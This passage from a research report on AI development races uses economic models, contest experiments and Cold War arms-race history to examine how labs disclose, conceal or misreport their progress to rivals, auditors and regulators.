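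Suppose the old technology takes 24 months on average to produce the product. Finding the new technology takes 12 months, and finishing the product with it takes another 3. Each firm spends 1 a month, the prize is 300, and the prior-use defence always succeeds. If firm A patents its discovery, firm B learns that A is well ahead and stops searching, because the old technology now gives it a better chance. If A says nothing, B keeps searching.

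B's prospects are worth 27 while it searches without knowing it should switch, and 31 once it knows. A can charge for the licence only what the new technology adds to those prospects, so informing B lowers A's fee. Patenting and licensing together are worth about 266 to A, and secrecy about 267. If the prize were 120, patenting would be worth more by a similar margin.

In this example, firms start to conceal when the prize exceeds about nine times the cost of finishing by the old route, provided that prior use is strongly protected. If the prior-use defence succeeds less than about 86 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both firms patent, however large the prize. A firm that could not sell a licence at all would keep the secret whatever the prize.

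Secrecy and patenting are worth nearly the same here, so a small outside reward could tip the decision. But in both Kim and Poggi's model and Kocourek's, a larger prize encourages concealment, and AI labs are competing for a very large prize.

### Warnings that reach a rival

A lab may want to tell one audience something it would rather hide from another. In Ding's model, a lab's safety warning also reaches its rival. Each warning also brings expenses, such as independent checks or removing sensitive details. The lab conceals its finding when this cost, plus what it expects to lose if the rival speeds up, exceeds the benefit of warning.

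In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that it faces an advanced lab. If the law required every lab to publish its findings, the rival would therefore always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs with a finding issue a warning 18 per cent of the time and other labs with a finding do so 28 per cent of the time. Exactly 60 per cent of warnings therefore come from advanced labs, and the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings.

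Paying labs to report makes the rival react more often. If the benefit of warning rises from 4 to 7 in the example, advanced labs report 33 per cent of the time and other labs 50 per cent, but the rival now speeds up after every warning. The warnings reduce the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at the lower benefit but increase it by 0.077 at the higher one. Anyone who studied only the published warnings would miss the change, because the share from advanced labs rises only from 60 to 61 per cent.

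### Who gains from a false close message

A lab that cares only about winning will often prefer a false report that the gap is wide to a false report that it is close. In Aoyagi's quadratic tournament, suppose the true gap is 2 units and the threshold is 1. One lab has worked out the true gap, while its rival believes whatever the auditor announces.

A leading lab wins 97.3 per cent of the time when its rival hears the truth. A false message that the race is close raises the rival's effort from 0.140 to 0.348, and the leader's chance of winning falls to 95.9 per cent. For a lab that is behind, the same message makes the leader work harder, and the follower's chance falls from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent. After allowing for effort, the false message reduces a lab's expected gain by about 1.6 per cent of the prize if it is ahead and about 0.7 per cent if it is behind.

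So falsely claiming that the race is close is useful mainly in a different kind of race or to influence someone outside the race. A leader like the one Kim and Poggi describe benefits because the claim keeps its rival searching for a technology that the leader already has. A leader might also want to calm a follower that would otherwise take a desperate gamble.

A lab that has secretly broken an agreement to slow down has a stronger motive to report falsely. In the earlier example of pacing, a lab benefited from breaking the agreement only if its rival took more than about 14 months to find out. With quarterly reports and a three-month threshold for counting labs as close, the cheating lab would need at least four false reports of closeness in a row before it benefited.

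A laggard that falsely claims to be close behind is probably trying to persuade its investors. The lie may prompt the leader to speed up, but that does the laggard little harm because it would probably lose anyway, so even modest extra funding would make the lie worthwhile. Investors should ignore the claim if it is unsupported, because every laggard would make it. The same claim from an auditor would help the laggard much more, which gives it a reason to deceive the auditor.

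A lab seeking permission to continue would tell the government that the race was too close for it to wait. If the lab wanted no delay at all, it would say this regardless of its lead, so the agency in the earlier example could learn nothing from the claim. The claim would help the lab's case only if an auditor confirmed it.

The effect of deception on safety depends on which lab is deceived. In the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*, with the same settings as before (*R* = 3, enmity 0.9 and a threshold of 1), the risk of disaster is zero when labs are at least 1 unit apart and know it. If the laggard tricks the auditor into reporting a close race, the leader gives up caution to beat a rival that could not have won anyway. The average risk for these pairs is then 8.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent under secrecy. If the leader tricks the auditor, the risk stays at zero, because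 the leader still knows that it can be careful and win, and the follower still cannot win.

Labs that expect some false reports of a close race also respond less to true ones. In Aoyagi's example, if half of all wide gaps were reported as close and no lab suspected it, average effort would be about 12 per cent higher than under secrecy. If the labs knew how common the false reports were, their effort after a close report would be 0.309 instead of 0.348, and average effort would return to its level under secrecy.

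### Scores that labs can manipulate

Most theory deals with two extremes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes one tradition that studies speakers who can withhold information but not lie, and another that studies cheap talk, in which speakers can lie freely. A lab that submits its models for testing falls between the two, because it can distort the result at some cost.

A lab can usually understate its model's abilities more easily than it can overstate them. A leader can lower its score by giving the auditor an older model or by not showing how to get the best out of a new one. A laggard cannot easily display abilities that its model lacks, although it can train the model on questions like those in the test. Both distortions make the gap look smaller and the auditor more likely to report falsely that the labs are close, but the auditor should expect the leader's to be harder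 to spot.

Frequent testing may add to the problem. Jiang (2021), in *Are Interim Performance Evaluations Optimal when the Evaluations are Subject to Manipulation?*, considers a manager whose pay depends on reports that the manager can manipulate. An interim evaluation lets the manager's later behaviour depend on the earlier result, which makes it easier to motivate the manager in the first period and reduces the manager's risk. But it also raises the expected cost of later manipulation, for which the employer has to compensate the manager. Interim evaluations are therefore worthwhile only if the manager is sufficiently risk-averse.

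In the tournament with quadratic costs, telling labs how close the race is can raise the cost of manipulation. Suppose each lab could inflate its final score at the same cost as making real progress. Labs would inflate more after hearing that the race was close, when a few points could decide it, and less after hearing that the gap was wide. As with effort, the average amount of inflation would be the same as under secrecy, but its average cost would be 12 per cent higher because the amount would vary with the message. Jiang's manager has no rival, so the comparison is loose. Still, a lab whose investors accept large risks would gain little from the reduction in risk that makes interim evaluations worthwhile.

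### What the remedies cost

Unlike voluntary proof, a third party with access to every lab can look for progress that a lab has not announced. But somebody outside the lab then learns its secrets, and Gill's result suggests that a leader will resist more strongly the more it fears a leak. If the auditor depends on the labs for work, listeners may also treat its announcements as unproven claims.

In the example with a benefit of 4, Ding adds a private channel through which labs can reach defenders without the rival seeing. About a third of the advanced labs that report use it, and the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points, even though the private channel reaches fewer defenders.

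Ding also suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold compulsory, confidential logs of labs' evaluations, which would show what the labs chose not to publish. But a lab that must record every dangerous finding may run fewer tests. Requiring the same openness from everyone can also backfire. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study firms that compete to be the first to invest in a risky project, and find this danger greatest when competition is severe. A moderate subsidy for disclosure works best in their model.

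Tests on undeployed models would show what a lab has built but not released. To prevent a lab from offering a weak model, the auditor would have to choose the model from the training records, run the test itself, and write new questions each time. This would use computing power, delay the lab's work, and expose an unreleased model to more people. Even then, a test measures only models that exist. A discovery that makes the next product quicker to develop, like the one in Kim and Poggi's race, would not affect any score until the lab had used it.

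Penalties deter lying if the expected fine exceeds the gain. In the pacing example, a lab that could hide its racing for 18 months would gain half a year's profit compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of catching it were one in five, the fine would have to be at least two and a half years' profit. Fines that large would also make honest mistakes ruinous, and labs might respond by reporting as little as the rules allowed.

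Whether labs are penalized for hiding information or burdened when they disclose it affects how they respond to one another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider several senders trying to influence the same listener. Under some conditions, if concealing or falsifying information is penalized, each sender reveals more when the others do. If disclosure is burdensome instead, each reveals less when the others reveal more, and the listener can end up worse off with an extra sender or better outside information. A regulator should therefore penalize lying and keep honest reporting easy. Long reviews and heavy redaction make honest reporting harder.

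The auditor could also randomise its threshold, which already helps with honest labs that stop just short of a known one. To see how this affects lying, suppose a leader gains 1 by avoiding a wide message and loses *h*²/4 by hiding *h* months of its lead. With a fixed threshold of three months, any leader between three and five months ahead would hide just enough to get under it. The auditor would see many labs that seemed to lead by slightly less than three months, and could not tell which were honest and which were really as much as five months ahead.

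If the auditor instead draws the threshold at random from between one and five months, hiding one month reduces the chance of a wide message by only 25 percentage points. Almost every leader in that range then hides half a month, including those two months ahead, who had no reason to lie before. Because they nearly all hide the same amount, the auditor can add it back to the leads they report.

Randomising the threshold makes the reports less reliable for labs that have kept an agreement to slow down. In the earlier example of noisy measurements, a fixed three-month threshold gave a false alarm in 13 per cent of reports, while the random threshold would give one in about 20 per cent because some draws are very strict. Labs that planned to resume racing after a single report of a wide gap would be safer with the fixed threshold and closer inspection of any lab that seemed to be just below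 it.

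## Experiments and field studies of feedback in contests

Most of the predictions so far come from models whose players calculate their best replies exactly. Experiments show what people actually do, and several have varied how much contestants learn about each other. These experiments cover spending, caution and trust in the source of that information, but in none were players told only that the gap between them was small.

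### Spending under four kinds of feedback

An auction experiment that Goel and colleagues ran with 180 undergraduates at NYU Abu Dhabi comes closest to testing an auditor's message. Pairs of players competed for a prize of 20 dirhams (about $5) in the two-stage all-pay auction described earlier, and each player started with 40 dirhams. Between the stages, depending on the policy, each player learned the exact amount of the other's first bid, whether it was higher or lower than their own, or only whether it had reached a cutoff, set at either 5 or 10 dirhams.

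Each student played five rounds under each policy, against a new opponent each time, and the order of the policies varied between sessions. In theory, the policy makes no difference, and each pair spends the value of the prize on average. The students spent more than that, by a similar margin under every policy.

| What players learned about the rival's first bid | Average spending by a pair, as a share of the prize | 95% confidence interval |
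|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | 107% | 103–111% |
| Whether it was higher than their own | 109% | 105–113% |
| Whether it had reached 5 dirhams | 107% | 103–111% |
| Whether it had reached 10 dirhams | 108% | 104–112% |

None of the differences between policies came near statistical significance, but the policies could still differ by up to about 6 per cent of the prize in either direction. The true range is probably a little wider, because the same 180 people played every game. In the tournament examples earlier, an auditor's messages lowered average effort by 1.4 per cent when going faster got steadily harder, and by 12 per cent when labs were close to the limit of their computing power. An experiment of this size would probably miss the smaller effect and detect the larger one.

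The experiment also did not compare secrecy with the other policies, since players faced secrecy only in five practice rounds. The result agrees with the theory of this auction, but it does not test the models in which messages change average effort.

Total bids can be similar even when players behave differently after the first stage. The next table compares equilibrium second-stage bids with the averages implied by Goel and colleagues' regressions. It covers players who saw exact bids, in pairs where the follower had bid nothing in the first stage. All amounts are shares of the prize.

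| Leader's head start | Leader's new bid, theory | Leader's new bid, experiment | Follower's new bid, theory | Follower's new bid, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Followers behaved roughly as predicted, but leaders eased off much less than predicted. With a head start of 0.4, they bid more than twice the predicted amount. In the earlier example, learning that the race was close, with a gap of 0.1 and not 0.4, raised new spending by half. On these estimates, it would raise spending by only 5 per cent, from about 0.85 to 0.89. The estimates are rough, because head starts and earlier spending together explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in later bids.

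What players had already spent also affected their later bids, which it should not do in equilibrium. For a given head start, followers who had bid one dirham more in the first stage bid about half a dirham more in the second. There was no clear effect for leaders. A lab that is behind but has already paid for its data centres might keep racing for the same reason, and telling it that the gap is wide would then calm it less than the theory implies. But the students chose their own first-stage bids, so the keenest players may simply have bid more in both stages. Goel and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with first-stage bids that the players don't choose.

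### Choices between speed and safety

The auction had no safety choice, whereas safety was the only choice participants made in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, discussed earlier in relation to caution. Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, played companies in a technology race of at least five rounds. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

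Unsafe development was faster, but a player who used it and then won or tied could lose all earnings from the race. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 7 each.

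Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, the same as those facing 60 per cent. The researchers had preregistered predictions that the higher risk would make people choose unsafe development less often and that a separate test of risk attitudes would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People facing a maximum of 10 per cent chose unsafe development more often, 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added that group months later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those facing 60 per cent, which weakens the comparison.

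The clearest finding, from unplanned analyses, is still that players tended to copy their rival's last move. Across all rounds after the first, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the round before, and the association held in every version of the analysis.

The evidence on position, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. The earlier estimate, that players who were ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, holds only if both players had just chosen safe development. If the player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the odds of choosing it again instead rise by nearly a fifth for each step ahead. Averaged over all situations, players who are ahead play unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difficulty is that unsafe play moves a player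 forward faster, so the players in front are often those who liked taking risks from the start.

The players could always see the exact gap, so a message that the race was close would have told them nothing new. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a message would make anyone more careful.

Another experiment, reported in *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals*, let players lie about their results. They lied more in a tournament than when their pay did not depend on beating someone, but only if both contestants were able to cheat. In the tournament, players who saw their rival's reported results continuously did not cheat more than those who saw them only at the end. The chance that a rival was cheating seems to have mattered more than the running score.

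### Reports from a sender with a stake

An auditor's report works only if labs believe it. Ederer and Fehr, in *Deception and Incentives*, tested belief directly with 192 science students in Zurich. Pairs of students played workers in a two-stage tournament much like Aoyagi's. In each stage, each student chose an effort between 1 and 100, and the marginal cost of effort rose more and more steeply.

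Some pairs heard nothing between the stages, and others got the true first-stage gap from the computer. In a third version, another student acted as a manager whose pay rose with the workers' output. The manager privately told each worker how large the gap was, and was free to lie.

With truthful reports, people behaved much as the theory predicts. Effort rose by 0.3 to 0.5 units for each unit by which the gap was smaller, and it fell less as a lead grew than as a deficit grew. Average second-stage effort was lower with truthful reports than with none, as Aoyagi's rule implies for costs of this shape, while first-stage effort was about the same. This is the best laboratory support for the effort calculations in the earlier sections, which are based on this kind of tournament. News that a race is close makes people work harder, but a policy of honestly reporting every gap can still reduce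 average effort.

Managers were free to lie, so in theory workers should have ignored their reports. Managers usually understated the gap, and the true gap was about twice the reported one, but many told the truth when the gap was already small and a lie would have gained them little. They reported a worker's own score honestly 90 per cent of the time. Workers correctly treated the reports as partly informative and allowed for some exaggeration.

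After a while, managers no longer benefited from lying. Over 15 rounds, effort in the version with managers gradually fell, and in the last three rounds first-stage effort was almost 25 per cent lower than in the other two versions. Workers' effort was about one unit lower for each report of a very small gap they had heard. In theory, first-stage effort should not depend on whether the later report is honest. Ederer and Fehr think people may dislike being lied to and respond by working less.

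A government that told labs the race was close to make them hurry might therefore succeed for only a few reports. In the experiment, 64 per cent of the workers cited reports of a very small gap when asked how they knew that a manager was lying. If frontier labs really are close, an honest auditor will report a small gap every quarter and will look just like a sender who always claims that the race is close. Publishing the reporting rule in advance would help, as would an occasional report of a wide gap when the rule calls for one. No manager in the experiment gained when workers eased off, and such a manager would have had the opposite reason to lie.

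### Leaderboards and design contests

Many real contests publish standings while they are still running. Goel and colleagues cite two studies of public leaderboards, by Lemus and Marshall (2021) and by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), and note that the two studies' results contrast. They also cite Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), who found that the effect of feedback depends on how effort turns into winnings. In one of their contests, each player receives a share of the prize in proportion to spending, while in the other, spending buys a proportional chance of winning the whole prize. Both give a player the same expected return, so in theory a player who cares only about average winnings should behave the same way in both. The different responses to feedback fit Halac and colleagues' theory, in which the best feedback depends on whether players share the prize.

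Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, studied 4,294 contests on an online platform where a firm, usually a small business, offers a prize for the best logo. The average contest lasted nine days, offered $295 and drew 116 designs from 37 designers. During a contest, the firm could rate designs from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and how many designs had received each rating, but not the ratings of particular rival designs.

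Feedback reduced participation but helped designers improve. A contest in which the firm rated every design drew about 14 fewer designers and 16 fewer designs than one in which it rated none, after allowing for the prize and other differences. Among designers whose first logo earned one star, 51 per cent of those who saw the rating before submitting again did better with their next logo, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not. Designers with higher first ratings had less room to improve, and for four-star logos the figures were 11 and 6 per cent.

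For an auditor, the decision to stay or quit matters more. About 70 per cent of designers whose first rating was one star submitted nothing further, while 61 per cent of those who got four or five stars submitted again. Strong competition drove out even highly rated designers. Gross estimated each designer's chance of winning at the time of their first rating, and found that designers were least likely to quit when it was about even and most likely to quit when it was close to zero or close to certain. This pattern agrees with most of the effort models.

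These comparisons are observational, so firms that rated designs may have differed from those that did not. To separate the effects, Gross estimated how much each design cost its designer, then simulated contests between three designers under different rules.

| Rule in the simulated contests | Number of designs, compared with no feedback | Number of five-star designs, compared with no feedback |
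|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all ratings | About 10% fewer | 5.5 times as many |
| Designers see the standings but cannot learn from them | About the same | 15% more |
| Designers learn from their own ratings but cannot see the standings | More | Nearly 9 times as many |

Almost all the gain in quality came from learning what the firm liked. An auditor who announced the gap between labs would not teach them how to build a better model, so the middle row is the nearest match, and in that row the news hardly changed the amount of work. The comparison between public and private ratings is also useful, because a lab already knows its own results. In the simulations, designers who saw only their own ratings submitted slightly more designs than they would have with no feedback. Showing them their rivals' ratings as well cut the number, mostly because some learned they were too far behind or too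 far ahead for more work to be worthwhile. The auditor's message that the gap is wide would have this effect. From the message that the gap is close, labs would learn that they were neither too far behind nor too far ahead.

Competition may also change the kind of work people do. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, measured how original each logo was and found that tougher competition led designers to try new ideas instead of adjusting old ones, until it became so heavy that they gave up. If labs responded in the same way, telling them the race is close could push them from scaling known methods towards trying untested ones. Someone tracking only their spending would not see this change.

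Trailing can make people careless without making them work more. Gross describes an experiment by Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009) in which competitors solved mathematical problems. A leaderboard had no significant effect on how many problems they attempted, but the weaker performers made more mistakes, possibly because they took risks to catch up. Telling a lab like A in the opening example that the race is close is supposed to correct this response.

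### How far students and designers stand in for labs

The prizes in the auction and the race were worth a few pounds, and a logo contest might pay a few hundred dollars, while labs are competing for markets that investors value in the trillions. Larger stakes usually make people think harder, so labs may follow the theory more closely than students do. But contestants spent more than the theory predicts in both the auction and the logo contests. Students in the auction spent 7 to 9 per cent more than the prize was worth, and Gross estimates that the designers' combined costs averaged about 140 per cent of the prize. Some of that may reflect benefits that the estimates leave out, such as practice or a stronger portfolio. People may also simply want to win, and the heads of AI labs seem to want that too. If so, a lab that learns it is far behind will give up less readily than the models predict,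 and telling labs that the race is close will re-motivate fewer of them because fewer will have been discouraged.

Averages over hundreds of people are also a poor guide to how a handful of companies will behave. In the auction, the size of the head start was almost no help in predicting a particular student's bid. With only about six frontier labs, the response to a message will depend heavily on who runs them, and one lab that reacts unusually could determine how fast the others move.

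Students in the auction and the Zurich tournament met a new opponent each round so that reputations would not affect the results. Labs face the same few rivals for years and can punish or reward each other, so these experiments leave out what would make joint restraint possible. The AI race experiment kept its pairs together, and players tended to copy each other, as they do in long-running prisoner's dilemmas. However, only the winner's own earnings were at risk, whereas in the race models a disaster caused by one lab also hurts the other. That shared risk gives a player who fears a careless rival a reason to slow down together with that rival and a reason not to let it win. Neither motive could operate in the experiment.

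A lab is also an organisation, whose managers have to explain themselves to investors and to staff who may leave for the leader, whereas a student who loses heart can just bid zero. A message may affect a lab mainly through its investors and staff, so studies of individuals are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the size of any effect. The Zurich tournament and, less directly, the logo contests provide evidence that people work harder when they learn that a contest is close. The auction suggests that the increase could be small.

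### A direct test of the close message

A direct test could adapt the Zurich tournament, which already includes luck, hidden effort and a reported gap. The computer would first give each player a random amount of progress and show it only to that player. Because chance would set the gap, this design could avoid the problem in the auction, where keen players gave themselves a lead.

Some pairs would then hear nothing, some would hear the exact gap, and some would hear only whether it was smaller than a threshold that everyone knew in advance. The most useful comparison is between pairs with the same true gap who were and were not told that it was below the threshold. To measure the average effect of threshold messages, the experimenter would also have to include the pairs who heard that the gap was wide.

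After the message, each player would decide how much to spend on going faster and how much speed to give up for safety. The less cautious the winner had been, the more likely it would be to cause a disaster that wiped out both players' earnings. Keeping the two decisions separate would let the experimenters detect a pair that spent no more after being told the race was close but stopped being careful.

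Some players would also need to misjudge the gap, because a message that the race is close might calm only labs that overestimate their rivals. Players who know exactly how the computer draws the gaps have no reason to overestimate each other. Before the message, each player could hear a rumour about the other's progress, knowing that a fixed share of rumours were false. Some would then believe that they were far behind when they were level, like lab A in the opening example, and others would wrongly believe that they were far ahead. The experimenter would pay players for accurate guesses about the gap, before and after the message, to check whether it had changed their beliefs. Running the game with a lot of luck and again with very little would test whether the message restores caution only when a trailing player still has a chance, as the race models predict.

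The size of the experiment would depend on the question. In Goel and colleagues' auction, the standard deviation of a pair's total spending was about 0.4 of the prize. With that much variation, an experiment comparing two policies would need about 1,050 separate pairs under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 per cent of the prize, and about 6,500 to detect a difference of 2 per cent. The immediate response to a message that the contest is close should be easier to detect. In the quadratic tournament with a threshold of 1, the message raised effort by 23 per cent, and about 50 pairs in each group would be enough to detect a change of that size in spending. If the response is nearer the 5 per cent implied by the auction, the experiment would again need more than a thousand pairs in each group.

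A later version could keep the same players together for many rounds and let them agree on a slower pace, with an auditor whose measurements sometimes raised false alarms. This would show whether repeated messages that the gap is small keep an agreement in place, and whether players still keep to it after the first message that the gap is wide. This version would be worth running with both students and managers of competing research teams, since managers have more practice judging how much a rival's progress should worry them.

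## Arms races in which rivals learned the true gap

Between 1944 and 1961, the United States learned at least three times that it had misjudged its rival partway through a race, over the atomic bomb, the first satellite and long-range missiles. The news came from spies, cameras and a rival's own launch, not from a neutral body. In two of the three cases the rival turned out to be far behind, so these episodes are better evidence about correcting a false fear than about hearing that a race is close.

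### The German bomb

Scientists in Nazi Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared Germany would also be the first to build an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Some of their reasons, according to HistoryNet, were that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the Americans and had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which can be used in a reactor, after an Allied raid.

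The fear was reasonable but wrong. Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, and the Allies took more than two years to find out. In November 1944 Alsos, the Allied mission that searched for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg and found a large store of scientists' papers that pointed to a small project nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, writes in *Rotblat Account* that the German failure was evident towards the end of 1944. Preston (2017) says the Allies were not certain until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945.

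The news may have reached the Allies much sooner. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, an abstract for a physics meeting, discusses a claim that the British spy Paul Rosbaud reported the German decision at the time. The evidence for this is thin. If the claim is true, the Allies had the right answer in 1942, but they had only one man's word for it, and relying on it would have been very risky.

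Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He came to doubt that Germany could match so large an effort, but *Joseph Rotblat* records that he kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, once he knew that the Germans had given up on a bomb. The laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

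The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Rotblat writes that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the theory would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, may already have had another rival in mind. Rotblat recalls him saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory of a conversation four decades earlier, but it suggests why news about Germany might have changed little. A race model with a fixed set of players does not account for a government finding another use for a powerful weapon it has built.

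Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the research, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. An earlier draft of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues says he wrote this to Roosevelt, but it cites a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945. Einstein regretted helping to start the race. By late 1944 the question was whether to stop a project months from success, and nearly everyone who faced that choice carried on.

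The bomb also carried a danger like the disaster in the race models. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and asked the government to allow time for more calculations. In the models, a leader whose rival is far behind can be fully cautious. Yet the United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, even though Teller and others were still worried, according to the draft. This is only weak evidence against the models, because the team had already shown that the disaster was very unlikely, and the war with Japan was still a reason to hurry.

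Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead matters, not the effect of news about a rival. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and the U.S. government spent heavily on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that a small lead had come to matter more. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which alone could explain much of the spending.

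### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had its own satellite programme, Vanguard. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry. After Sputnik he made Vanguard a priority. An American launch failed in December, and the first successful American launch came at the end of January 1958, four months after the Soviet one.

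Nobody could dismiss the news as a boast, because anyone with a suitable radio could pick up the satellite's signal. The signal showed who led but not by how much, though American officials knew their own schedule and could tell they were not years behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as their main example of a race that became more dangerous when rivals saw they were close.

Sputnik clearly sped up the American satellite program, but the four months between Sputnik and Explorer 1 are a poor measure of how much. Explorer 1, the first American satellite to succeed, flew on an Army rocket instead of Vanguard, and the Army had flown that type of rocket before Sputnik. Much of the quick recovery therefore came from letting an existing team launch, not from engineers working faster.

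Sputnik also changed what was at stake, because it went up on a version of the rocket that the Soviet Union had just tested as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, the American government responded to the two achievements by commissioning new science and engineering studies, giving college students more financial help, and beginning or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Fear of attack would explain the weapons programmes, and so would politics, but losing a race to put up a satellite would not. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that playing up Sputnik served the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960.

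It is hard to say whether the launch made anyone less careful. Haste may have caused the December failure, but early rockets often failed. The failure also hurt only the American programme, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik showed Americans that they had underestimated Soviet rocketry, they soon began to overestimate it. In 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a coming "missile-lag period" that would be most critical from 1960 to 1964 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power", according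 to the Arms Control Association.

Professional analysts believed him too. A June 1959 CIA paper, described in Bird and Bird's collection, accepted his claim about mass production as fact. In reality, the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviets deployed it at only one location.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. The table draws on the joint estimate of August 1960 (reprinted by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*), a CIA memorandum (*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, 1961), and the corrected estimate of September 1961 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

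| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In the 1960 estimate, analysts acknowledged that they had too little direct evidence to determine the size of the Soviet missile programme, so they reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote. Years of searching had found no deployed missiles, and he thought his colleagues were wrong not to treat that as evidence.

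The Air Force always gave the highest estimates. It had an interest in doing so because it would operate most of the new American missiles, but it may not have been lying. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's defence secretary in 1961, says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force misread the data and that nobody meant to mislead.

To correct the estimate, the agencies had to show that the Soviet Union had no large missile force, which required pictures of nearly every possible site. American spy planes never covered enough of the country, but the first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to have missile sites. Meanwhile, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had told the CIA that Khrushchev was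 bluffing.

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number of Soviet missiles at four. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with about 40 American missiles, and McNamara's tables support that figure, showing 36 Atlas and 6 Titan missiles in mid-1961. But the officials deciding what to build did not know the true Soviet number. They had an estimate of 10 to 25, from which the Air Force dissented.

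Correcting the public's belief was harder. The National Park Service says that Eisenhower's government could not publish what it knew without revealing its spying. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that the new administration had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. The White House was embarrassed when McNamara told reporters this, because Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that the Soviets were ahead. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that a Republican newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Gilpatric formally announced the American lead in a speech that October. The claim was true, but the government also had strong reasons to make it. Gilpatric told WGBH that it wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

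### What the correction changed

Kennedy's first defence plan, in 1961, tripled the rate of building Polaris submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman, an ICBM kept in underground silos. The administration did not reverse these decisions after the estimate fell. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House within days of the new estimate, proposed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By September 1967, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech that year, the United States had all 1,000, along with 656 missiles on submarines.

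In the memorandum, McNamara asked for $8.9 billion for long-range nuclear forces in the next budget, 78 per cent of it to pay for decisions made in earlier years. But he also asked for 150 more Minuteman missiles and six more submarines, so old commitments can't explain the whole request.

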